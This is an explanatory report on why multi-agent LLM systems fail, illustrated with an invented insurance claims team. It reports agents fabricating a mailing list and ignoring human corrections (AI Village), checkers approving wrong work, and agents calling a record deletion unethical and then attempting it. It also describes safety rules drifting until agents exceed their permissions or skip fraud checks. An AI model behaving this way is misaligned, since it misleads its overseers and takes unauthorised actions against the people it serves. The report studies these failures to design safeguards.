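The market price scored 0.152, so none of the arrangements improved on it. The differences in accuracy may also be due to chance, since none of the ten pairwise comparisons was significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming even the largest gaps would take about 500 questions. They did not test a single agent doing the whole job, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a team was worthwhile. The differences in cost are clearer, although they depend partly on how the software reuses text. In this experiment, the orchestrator cost three times as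 much as averaging separate forecasts and gave no measurable benefit.

Isolated agents did reasonably well in this experiment but badly in most of Kim and colleagues' tests. Part of the reason may be how their answers were combined. Averaging probabilities lets some errors cancel out, while joining answers together without comparing them keeps every mistake. Isolation also makes agents easier to control, because a fault in one can't reach another through a message and staff can stop one without disturbing the rest. But the insurer still needs a sound way to combine the results, and it can't sensibly average "covered" and "not covered".

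A chain gives staff places to intervene. The insurer can hold a claim between assessment and payment, and a reviewer can read the log in order. But later agents build on whatever they receive. On one question about an American football game, where the answer turned out to be yes, the other four arrangements had no useful information and gave yes a 50 percent chance. The chain gave it 25 percent because its last stage treated the empty analysis from the earlier stages as evidence.

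With a star, people can direct the work and see how the parts fit together from one place. Kim and colleagues also found that stars lost track of earlier facts less often than single agents did, at 8.3 percent compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent. But a star depends on its orchestrator. In the sabotage experiments, in both systems where Huang and colleagues made the comparison, a fault in the agent that gave instructions did more damage than one in the agent that carried them out. An orchestrator also can't always control its sub-agents while they work. In 2025, Anthropic's lead agent had to wait for its sub-agents to finish and could not redirect them in the meantime, so a stop command must reach the sub-agents directly.

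A full network can survive the loss of any one agent and lets each agent question the others. It is also the hardest arrangement to follow, because the number of pairs that can communicate grows from three with three agents to 45 with ten. Unless the design gives someone the final say, nobody can overrule the group when it settles on a wrong answer. On a question about the oil price, the debating agents ended at 12 percent, while the chain gave 85 percent and was right.

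Mixed arrangements can combine these weaknesses. Kim and colleagues' hybrid needed 44 turns per task, compared with 28 for the star, and coordination failures rose from 1.8 to 12.4 percent. In a deep tree, each orchestrator would manage fewer agents, but every level adds another summary between the people in charge and the work. Huang and colleagues' hierarchies had only three or four agents, so their good results are weak evidence about large trees. For the hotel fire, a small star whose orchestrator reports to an adjuster would be easier to control, with the payment handled in a separate workflow that no agent can change.

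## Specifying the work, the handoffs and the checks

A team with a sensible topology can still fail because nobody told an agent when to stop, or because a message left out something that the next agent needed. Such failures need no attacker and no bad intent. Most research on them builds on a list of failure modes called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

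### How the list was made

Six experts read 150 traces from five agent teams, which worked mostly on programming and mathematics. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of expected failures. They labelled what they saw, compared labels, and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

Three experts tested whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. They separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with new traces each time. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of labels on which people agree and c is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The experts averaged 0.88 in the final rounds,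 which is high, but the result rests on few traces and the experts had written the definitions together.

An LLM judge (OpenAI's o1) then took over the labelling. With some of the experts' labelled examples in its prompt, it agreed with them on 94 percent of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most failures are absent from most traces. The judge found 77 percent of the failures the experts had marked, and 83 percent of the failures it reported were correct. The experts also tried the definitions on two more systems, with a kappa of 0.79. The judge then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems, at an average cost of $1.80 per trace.

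The teams ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. They failed 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks, depending on the system. Some tasks were deliberately easy, such as writing a Sudoku or tic-tac-toe program.

The table lists the 14 failure modes, with invented examples from the insurer.

| Category | Failure mode | Share | Example |
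|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% | The assessment agent skips a required price comparison |
| | Stepping outside the role | 1.5% | The triage agent decides how much to pay |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | The assessment agent keeps looking up the same policy |
| | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% | An agent loses an answer that the policyholder gave |
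| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Two agents go on discussing a settled claim |
| Coordination (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | The agents begin a half-assessed claim again |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | The assessment agent guesses a missing date |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | The assessment agent starts comparing kitchen designs |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% | The triage agent doesn't pass on a second invoice |
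| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The assessment agent disregards a warning about a duplicate claim |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | An agent concludes that the policy doesn't cover the damage, then approves the claim |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ending too early | 6.2% | The triage agent closes a claim before the invoice arrives |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | Nobody compares the payment with the policy |
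| | Checking wrongly | 9.1% | The checker approves a sum above the policy's limit |

The percentages are shares of all the failures the judge labelled, and one run can contain several. Repeated steps made up 15.7 percent of those failures, which is different from occurring in 15.7 percent of runs.

The category names may also overstate the role of teamwork. The largest item under coordination is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without other agents. Without that item, coordination would account for about 19 percent of failures.

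Some failures also do more damage than others. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, another team that writes software, Cemri and colleagues found that failure to recognise when to stop occurred only in unsuccessful runs. Poor checking was also common in successful runs, since a team can succeed without good checks if its work happens to be right.

### What later studies found

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied the same labels to agents running on three newer models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The agents worked alone, diagnosing faults in computer systems, so the results can't confirm the coordination failures. They show that several of the other failures persist in newer models and don't require a team. Repetition was the most common failure with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in at least 59 percent of both successful and failed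 runs, so some of it may be a normal part of searching. Incorrect checking was much more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 66 percent of that model's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates between agents on 7,300 tasks, using open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. They built a taxonomy of errors from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, with language models doing most of the sorting. To check the taxonomy, people who had not seen it described what went wrong in 200 of the failed debates, and 93.4 percent of the errors they described matched one of its detailed labels.

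The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9 percent of the failed debates. A high figure is expected, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, left an error uncorrected. A comparison with 500 successful debates shows that the groups differed less in whether the agents made mistakes than in what happened afterwards. Of the successful debates, 91.2 percent also contained at least one error, and mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent. But the agents stuck with a wrong framing of the question in 60 percent of failed debates and only 8 percent of successful ones.

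### Roles and stopping conditions

Many of the design failures come from instructions that leave something unspecified. The triage agent's instructions should state what it decides, what it must leave to others, what counts as finished and who may close a claim. They also need a rule for claims that stay incomplete, such as passing them to a member of staff after two unanswered letters.

ChatDev shows why it matters which agent can end the work. Its agents play the staff of a software company, and the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. Cemri and colleagues changed the instructions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the reviewer to look for unusual cases. ChatDev then completed 11 of 32 programs (34.4 percent), up from 8 (25 percent). Because they tested both changes together,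 the result doesn't separate the effect of clearer roles from that of better reviewing.

In a larger test, two agents in the AG2 framework attempted 200 mathematics problems, with six repetitions. Clearer instructions, including a section on checking the answer, raised the success rate with GPT-4 from 84.75 to 89.75 percent.

In debates, however, Pitre and colleagues found no detectable effect from giving agents explicit roles. The results may be compatible, because all the agents in a debate answer the same question, so roles divide little of the work, whereas in ChatDev the role determined who could end the work. If that explanation is right, the insurer will gain more from deciding who may close a claim than from telling an agent that it is an experienced adjuster.

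Agents can also fail to follow clear instructions. When asked for a Wordle game with a new word each day, ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed list of words, and it did so again when the request explicitly ruled one out. Important requirements therefore need to be checked as well as stated in the prompt.

### Handoffs with required fields

Suppose a policyholder leaves the incident date blank on her form but attaches a plumber's invoice dated 18 May. The triage agent writes: "Water damage in kitchen, plumber's invoice of 18 May for 4,000 dollars, documents attached." The assessment agent takes 18 May as the date of the damage. Her policy lapsed on 15 May, so the assessment agent rejects the claim. But the pipe burst on 11 May, when she was still insured.

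A structured handoff replaces the sentence with a record that has required fields, and a short program checks the record before the assessment agent receives it. The incident date is missing, so the program sends the record back. But if the program accepts only a date, the triage agent may enter 18 May just to get the record through. The field should therefore also allow "not stated", with a rule for what happens next. In this case, the program holds the claim and asks the policyholder for the date. The policyholder replies that the pipe burst on 11 May, and the assessment can begin.

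The record can also make terms unambiguous. A status field that allows only "documents received", "assessed" and "approved for payment" prevents the mix-up over "complete". But a required field won't reveal a misread date, because 17 May is as valid a date as 11 May. To help catch such errors, the record should include the exact words from the form and a link to the original, so that the next agent can compare them.

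Published designs suggest other useful fields. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over interrupted work. One of its examples separates facts recorded by software, such as which files changed, from the previous agent's notes about what it thinks the problem is. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how approval rules weaken as agents pass on work. Its source records list who can resolve a missing approval, which actions remain forbidden meanwhile and what the agent may do instead. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computer simulations, an engineer approves the plan before an agent carries it out. That agent receives only the plan, so each step has to make sense without the earlier discussion.

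Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested how much structure helps in 48 invented office tasks, such as granting access to a computer system. In each task, an orchestrator read a request with two mandatory requirements and wrote a handoff for two workers and a third agent, which made the final decision. The table shows the results with a small model, Qwen3-8B, when nobody interfered with the messages.

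| Handoff | Met all requirements | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured record | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Structured record with an LLM checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| List of requirements, checked by code | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| The same, with a perfect list | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Structure alone made little difference. Checking the decision prevented most of the violations, but mainly because the team then made no decision. That may be worthwhile for the insurer, since a claim that waits for a person costs less than a wrong payment. But the team would save much less work if two claims in five went to staff.

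The last row shows that the remaining violations came from incomplete lists of requirements. The orchestrator had to write each list from the request, and about one list in five lacked the requirement that the task was designed to test, so the code couldn't enforce it.

With two other models, the list checked by code did slightly worse than the plain structured record. It let through violations in 11.1 percent of runs with gpt-oss-20b and 16.7 percent with gemma-4-12b, compared with 2.8 and 8.3 percent for the record. A check that helps one model may therefore not help another, though Chen and colleagues did not test whether these gaps could be due to chance.

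### Asking instead of guessing

Agents often guess when they should ask. In one trace that Cemri and colleagues describe, an agent discovered that an app expected a phone number as the username but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor kept trying to log in with the wrong details and never asked what the app required.

A required field would have helped if someone had known beforehand that the username format mattered. *SHIELDA* (2025), which catalogues ways of handling errors in agent systems, also recommends messages that state the sender's assumptions, and a follow-up prompt whenever expected information is missing. Cemri and colleagues doubt that message formats will be enough. They think the agents lacked a model of what other agents needed to know, and that future LLMs may need training to form one, but they did not test this interpretation.

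Cemri and colleagues also suggest that an agent should ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, but Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence. The insurer could instead use simpler triggers that a program can detect, such as a field marked "not stated" or two documents with different dates. These won't catch every ambiguity, but they don't require the agent to notice that it is unsure. There is little evidence on how much clarification helps by itself, because the experiments changed several things at once. Each question also delays the claim, so the insurer has to decide which gaps are worth asking about.

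### Checking against the original request

Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents did superficial work even when they were told to be thorough. For example, ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that didn't follow the rules of chess, because they checked that it compiled but no one checked that it did what the user wanted.

In a second repair, ChatDev's work went back for correction until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, or until the team reached a maximum number of rounds. The team then completed 40.6 percent of the 32 programs, up from 25 percent originally. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, success rose only from 89.6 to 91.5 percent. In one place, Cemri and colleagues attribute the larger gain to a check against the overall goal, but elsewhere they describe the loop, so it isn't clear which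 helped.

Giving one agent the job of checking had mixed results in mathematics. Researchers rearranged the AG2 team into a solver, a programmer and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the work. Success rose from 84.25 to 88.83 percent with GPT-4o, but only from 84.75 to 85.5 percent with GPT-4, a gain that could easily be chance.

The final checker needs the user's original request, because any summary may have left something out. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which policy facts survived when one agent did the whole job, but weakened or disappeared in 85 percent of cases when an orchestrator passed them to sub-agents. They also cite *MasDrift*, which found that showing agents the original request again at each call reduced unauthorised actions.

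At the insurer, the checker would therefore receive the claim form, the invoice, the policy and the proposed payment, but not the triage agent's account of them. Code can compare the dates, the payee and the policy limit. Deciding whether 4,000 dollars is reasonable for the damage requires judgement, and an LLM judge that runs on the same model as the team may miss the same errors.

### How seldom later agents repair a bad plan

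By the time of a final check, the original mistake may be hard to undo. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) traced errors from one agent to the next. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor that could see the planner's answer worked out its own, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions.

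Barrak's tables show about 900 wrong answers from planners and about 690 at the end. Two further agents therefore reduced the number of errors by only about a quarter, counting the new ones they introduced. He reports repair rates of 1.3 to 10 percent, depending on the model and its role. These rates look lower because they appear to be shares of all cases, including those with nothing to repair.

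The effect also depended heavily on the questions. On a set of logic problems, 478 wrong plans led to 436 wrong final answers. When Gemini, the most accurate planner, went first on these problems, wrong answers rose slightly, from the planner's 129 to 138 at the end of the chain. Later agents helped most where the planner was weak. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4o's weak plans on general exam questions, where wrong answers fell from 213 to 84.

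Barrak also compared simple chains with ones that used structured handoffs. The largest gain was for three Claude agents, which answered 61.4 percent of a set of programming questions correctly in a simple chain and 97.6 percent with structured handoffs. But Claude's planners in the structured chains were right about 96 percent of the time before they handed anything on, so something other than the handoff, such as a difference in the prompts, probably explains most of the gain.

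Multiple-choice answers are a poor substitute for real plans, which can be partly right but may be even harder to repair. Reid and colleagues list long-term planning among the tasks where agents struggle most, because there is no correct answer to compare a plan with and early errors affect all later steps. For the hotel fire, an adjuster could spend ten minutes reading the orchestrator's plan before three agents start work on it. Otherwise, if the plan leaves out the loss of income, the agents may write good reports that answer the wrong questions.

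Giving agents better evidence may do more to help them recover than adding agents to the team. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on questions that require facts from several sources. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

### Letting code run the procedure

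Some of these failures involve work that does not require a language model. Jha and colleagues at IBM moved much of this work into ordinary code. Their task was to find the cause of a fault in a large computer service, where one failing component can make many others fail.

In their system, a program keeps a map of the components and a list of those it still has to examine. It takes one component from the list, collects the relevant logs and gives them to the model. The model labels the component as healthy, the origin of the fault, a symptom of a fault elsewhere, or undecided. The program records the label. If the label differs from the previous one, the program puts the neighbouring components back on the list. If the label keeps changing, the program marks the component as undecided and moves on. It stops when the list is empty or the budget runs out.

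They tested this on 35 faults, with three runs each. The table shows how often the model identified the true cause in at least two of the three runs. In the middle column, a single agent received the same procedure as written instructions and had to follow it without the program.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Agent told the procedure | Code running the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 88.6% |
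| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 0% | 88.6% |

All three models did worse when given the written procedure, but much better when the same procedure was run as code. Keeping track of the investigation seems to have interfered with the diagnosis. With the coded procedure, GPT-5.1 read more than twice as much text, while Gemini 3 Flash read about a third less.

The baseline was one agent, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the method would improve a team. It also relied on a map of how the components depend on each other, and many tasks have nothing comparable. Jha and colleagues argue that code eliminates MAST's design and verification failures, which they put at more than two thirds of the total. But they give exactly the same percentages as Cemri and colleagues, so the estimate isn't an independent measurement on their own agents. The program controls which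 component the model examines, what the system remembers and when the search ends, but it can't tell whether a label is correct.

The insurer could use the same idea without a map. A program would track the status of each claim, block any jump from "documents received" to "approved for payment", and limit how often the agents can repeat a search. This would turn much of the team into a workflow, though the agents would still read the documents and judge the damage.

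### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures they list. They compare teams of agents with human organisations, which can fail badly even when everyone in them is competent.

There is good evidence that the model matters a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, with the plain structured record and no check, violations occurred in 56.2 percent of runs with Qwen3-8B and 2.8 percent with gpt-oss-20b. Gemini 3 Flash was also far better than GPT-5.1 at diagnosing faults before Jha and colleagues added any code. Someone who expects models to keep improving could reasonably regard many of these remedies as temporary.

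The best opposing evidence comes from Cemri and colleagues' own tests of a weaker model (CodeLlama-7B) and a stronger one (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. The table shows how often four of the failures occurred in 100 traces of each combination of model and framework.

| Failure | ChatDev, weaker model | ChatDev, stronger model | MetaGPT, weaker model | MetaGPT, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
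| Drifting off the task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Repeating finished steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Checking too little or not at all | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |

The stronger model almost never drifted off task in either system. In ChatDev, it repeated steps and failed to stop when the work was done nearly as often as the weaker model, but in MetaGPT it rarely failed to stop. Since the model was the same, this difference came from the system around it. The stronger model checked its work more reliably in ChatDev, so neither system was better at everything.

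These models are old, and a much stronger one might stop at the right time even in ChatDev. The experiments by Jha, Pitre, Chen and their colleagues used newer models, but none tested the strongest models of late 2026 in a team. The conjecture is therefore plausible for problems with stopping and repetition, but less plausible for failures such as drifting off the task, which became much less common with a better model.

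Some gaps will remain however good the models become. No model can work out the date of a burst pipe from a record that doesn't contain it, although a better one would be more likely to request it. The insurer also has to decide what it means by "complete" and write that down, because a model can't determine that on its own. A better model may not need the checks, however, and some may even get in its way, so when the insurer changes models, it should rerun a set of old claims with and without each check.

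## When agents reinforce one another's errors

Each agent added to a team can catch a mistake or repeat it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways a whole team can end up with the same error.

In a cascade, one agent makes a mistake and the next accepts it as valid input, as when the insurer's assessment agent relied on a misread date. In a false consensus, agents that are supposed to check each other by voting or discussion settle on the same wrong answer. If three agents vote on whether a policy covers mould and all misread the same clause, their agreement makes the mistake look well supported.

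Shared-understanding drift is more gradual and may have no identifiable first mistake. Suppose the insurer's agents are supposed to mark a claim "urgent" when nobody can live in the home. One agent marks a flooded garage as urgent because the boiler is in it. Another treats that claim as a precedent for a garage without a boiler, and a month later half of all claims are marked urgent. Each step was reasonable given the one before, but the agents no longer use the word as the insurer intended.

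Checking work when one agent passes it to another can stop an error from cascading. This check doesn't help when agents that vote on an answer are prone to the same mistake, and drift is noticeable only when someone compares the team's work with something outside the team.

### The contact list that never existed

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each has its own computer and a memory that it writes itself, and they all share a group chat. In spring 2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate "Resonance", a story they had written. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

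AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Reid and colleagues report that every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the names, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's attempt included three venues, and o3's included some local media outlets.

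According to the AI Village organisers, each agent spent more than eight hours on the search. The agents ran for about two hours a day, so this was roughly all their working time over the four days. The event still took place, with 23 guests.

In AI Digest's day-by-day log, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser tried to correct a related error, the agents' false belief that the team had lost responses to its sign-up form. He told them that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". He wrote this on day 73 of the project, while the log places the users' corrections about the list on day 63. The confusion may therefore have lasted longer than four days, but a language model wrote the log's narrative, which carries a warning about inaccuracies.

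The case began as a cascade, but the error then persisted through the file and the agents' memories without further input from o3. This may be why the corrections failed for so long. Messages in the chat did not remove the empty file or the four sets of notes, and the agents read those again the next day. Correcting a team like this probably requires removing the false entries as well as contradicting them.

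The organisers describe such events as existence proofs. They ran one copy of each model, once, so we can't estimate from this case how often this happens. o3 was also unusually prone to inventing things, and the organisers removed it after months of similar trouble. By the end of 2025, they had not seen GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, invent resources in this way. Copying has also helped the agents. In a contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents that copied others' choice of game scored higher than they would have alone.

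### How often models make the same mistake

A team that relies on several opinions needs agents that make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using more than 350 models. For each pair, they took the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

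In the best-known result, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. This figure comes from 71 models that answered 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the right answer would then count as sharing an error.

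Buying models from different companies may help less than one would expect. In the set of 71, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than others, once the researchers accounted for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average ones. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

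*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions, out of some 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent.

These studies used older models, but a recent test suggests that the problem remains. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Weak models alone wouldn't explain the vote's lower accuracy, because 15 models that were each right only 70 percent of the time would produce a correct majority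 on about 95 percent of questions if their errors were independent.

The more important number for the insurer is how often its agents are wrong together. The 60 percent figure doesn't measure this, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

### What a vote can fix

Suppose five agents decide by majority vote whether a policy covers some damage, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 percent. (The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four agents are wrong.) Voting therefore removes more than nine tenths of the errors a single agent would make.

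Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases a clause misleads all five agents at once. Each agent is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, so its error rate in the remaining cases is about 5.3 percent. If the agents err independently in those cases, the majority is wrong in about 0.13 percent of them. The majority's overall error rate is therefore 5 percent plus 95 percent of 0.13 percent, or about 5.1 percent.

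The next table shows the same calculation for other cases. Every voter in it is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Cases in which all voters share an error | Wrong majority, 5 voters | Wrong majority, 13 voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

If the voting agents share an error in 5 percent of cases, adding eight more agents barely reduces how often the majority is wrong. Reducing shared errors to 1 percent of cases cuts wrong majorities by about two thirds with the same number of agents.

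This calculation helps in judging claims of very high reliability. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr that divides a job into small actions and gives each action to five agents. The system groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group as the result. When the vote is divided, it adds agents, up to 13. Patel and colleagues report that, in work such as processing invoices and analysing contracts, errors fell from 5 percent of actions to 3.4 per million, the target of Six Sigma, a quality standard from manufacturing.

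Thirteen independent agents with a 5 percent error rate could do even better, with a wrong majority about once per million votes. But Patel and colleagues also put the correlation between the errors of different model families at about 0.08, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the models always fail together. With correlated errors, their upper limit on the error rate is (1 − ρ) × E + ρ × p, where ρ is the correlation, E is the error rate of an independent vote and p is the error rate of one agent. For these 13 agents, the second term alone is 0.08 × 5 percent, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the formula doesn't support a rate of 3.4 per million.

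The paper nevertheless concludes that a vote of 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the target. This seems to be an algebra error. By the same formula, 11 agents miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

If the first five agents vote four to one, the system accepts the majority answer without asking more agents. On a question with two possible answers, at least four of the five would be wrong in about 30 cases per million, even if their errors were independent. Confirming an error rate of 3.4 per million by measurement would also take millions of actions with known answers.

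Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share. Voting may still be worth paying for, because even an error rate of about 0.5 percent, the upper limit for five agents, would be a tenfold improvement on one agent. But the insurer can't assume that it will make only three or four wrong decisions in a million.

### Discussion before a vote

The agents in these calculations answer separately. If they talk first, they may influence each other. In the extreme case, all five give the first speaker's answer, and the error rate is 10 percent again, the same as for one agent.

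Reid and colleagues attribute this tendency to training that makes models agreeable to their users. In a team, an agent may defer to other agents in the same way, and each one that does adds to the apparent majority that the next one sees. Reid and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who found substantial conformity in a range of leading models, and Zhu and colleagues, who found that an agent's confidence in its first answer was strongly related to whether it later conformed.

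Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a study of debates in which the pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. In their own forecasting experiment, an exploratory analysis suggested that having agents discuss until they agreed was worse than the other arrangements, but the formal tests didn't confirm this.

Less is known about what happens after a group has settled on a wrong answer. Reid and colleagues point out that current tests measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer, not how hard it is to correct the agent afterwards. The behavior of the AI Village agents suggests that correcting a wrong answer can be harder than preventing it.

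### How rules weaken as work is passed on

Agents can lose a rule in much the same way they gain a false fact. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how, after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains and the next agent takes it as given.

Suppose the insurer lets its agents book a hotel room before a manager signs if a family's home has flooded, but requires a signature first for any other payment above 5,000 dollars. The triage agent summarises this as "emergency, payment may go ahead before signature". The payment agent then sends 9,000 dollars for a new kitchen. No agent decided to break the rule, but the summary left out that the exception covers only hotel rooms.

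*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift, meaning that a safety rule loses its practical force as work moves through a team, even if it still appears in the original instructions. The paper distinguishes five forms, shown here with examples from the insurer.

| Form of drift | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory | A summary leaves out the limits on emergency payments |
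| Authority | An agent that may only read policies starts to edit them |
| Information flow | A medical report reaches the payment agent, which doesn't need it |
| Accountability | The log shows a payment but no evidence that anyone approved it |
| Utility-induced | The team closes more claims by skipping the fraud check |

The forms overlap, since a rule missing from a summary may well lead to a leak. Li, Ma and colleagues propose keeping important rules outside the conversation, as signed records that state where each rule applies, which version is current and when it expires. Before a critical action, a program checks the proposal against the current records and the agent's permissions, then allows or blocks it and logs the reason. The check doesn't depend on an agent's summary of the rule, so the payment program would look for a signature no matter how the triage agent had described the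 emergency.

They tested part of this idea on 4,979 existing traces from healthcare, finance, law and business. Without protection, private information leaked into the final output in 27.2 percent of the traces and into messages between agents in 68.8 percent. A filter on the final output reduced leaks there to 2.9 percent but did not reduce leaks in messages. When a program also checked messages and entries in shared memory, leaks in messages fell to 3.3 percent, but 5.7 percent of traces still had a leak somewhere.

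The test shows how much a check of the final answer can miss. It doesn't show how often rules get lost in summaries, because Li, Ma and colleagues measured only leaks and record-keeping. They also replayed old traces rather than running live agents, so nobody knows whether the agents would have found another route or failed at the task once the program removed information. Task failure is a real risk, because in a further replay the strictest policy prevented every forbidden disclosure but also removed all the information the output was allowed to contain. A more selective policy kept the permitted information and reduced forbidden disclosures to 1.7 percent.

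Some rules are also too vague for a program to check. Code can detect a signature, but it can't easily determine whether an agent has been "careful with this data". Li, Ma and colleagues accept this and would leave such rules to written policy or human review.

An agent can break a rule that it has just stated correctly. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, studied what they call safety drift, in which an agent refuses an unsafe request and later acts on it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four tasks. The agents could read and write files and run code for up to ten turns. Two tasks presented a dilemma, such as whether to change a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child. A third asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the fourth was a harmless calculation.

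In one trace, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, then repeatedly read the patient database and tried to run code that would remove the record. Yu and colleagues saw similar patterns in several models. On the harmless task, some agents found the right answer, then kept repeating the same calculation until they ran out of turns.

Yu and colleagues tested single agents on four tasks, using models that are now old, so their study can't show how common the problem is in current teams. They also counted any tool use on a harmful or dilemma task as a violation, even reading a file, which may exaggerate the gap between what agents said and what they did. They propose a software layer that compares an agent's stated intention with its next action and blocks the action if the two don't match. They only simulated it on traces they had already collected, where it caught the violations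 and raised no false alarms on the harmless task.

The result still matters for a team because the next agent often sees only what the previous one wrote. If the assessment agent writes in its note that it has refused to approve a claim, the insurer should also check that no approval reached the payment queue.

### Remedies and their limits

Mixing models is the usual remedy for shared errors. Patel and colleagues report that the correlation between errors was 0.42 with one model, 0.18 when they added random variation to its answers, and about 0.08 with different model families. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that mixing models from different companies made much less difference, though they measured correlation differently. The AI Village team used models from three companies and still spent days looking for the list. The insurer should therefore test candidate models on old claims and choose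 voters that fail on different cases.

Blind first votes protect against conformity. Each agent records its answer before seeing anyone else's, and if a discussion follows, the agents speak in varying order. Staff can then see whether the discussion changed a correct answer. But blind voting doesn't help when all the agents independently misread the same clause, and it delays any benefit from sharing evidence.

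A team can also appoint one agent to argue against the majority. Reid and colleagues list this among the changes to agents' instructions that can reduce conformity, along with asking each agent to reconsider its answer. Telling agents to challenge each other's work also helped in the sabotage experiments described earlier. But an appointed critic may object to right answers as readily as to wrong ones, so the insurer should require it to cite something specific, such as a policy clause.

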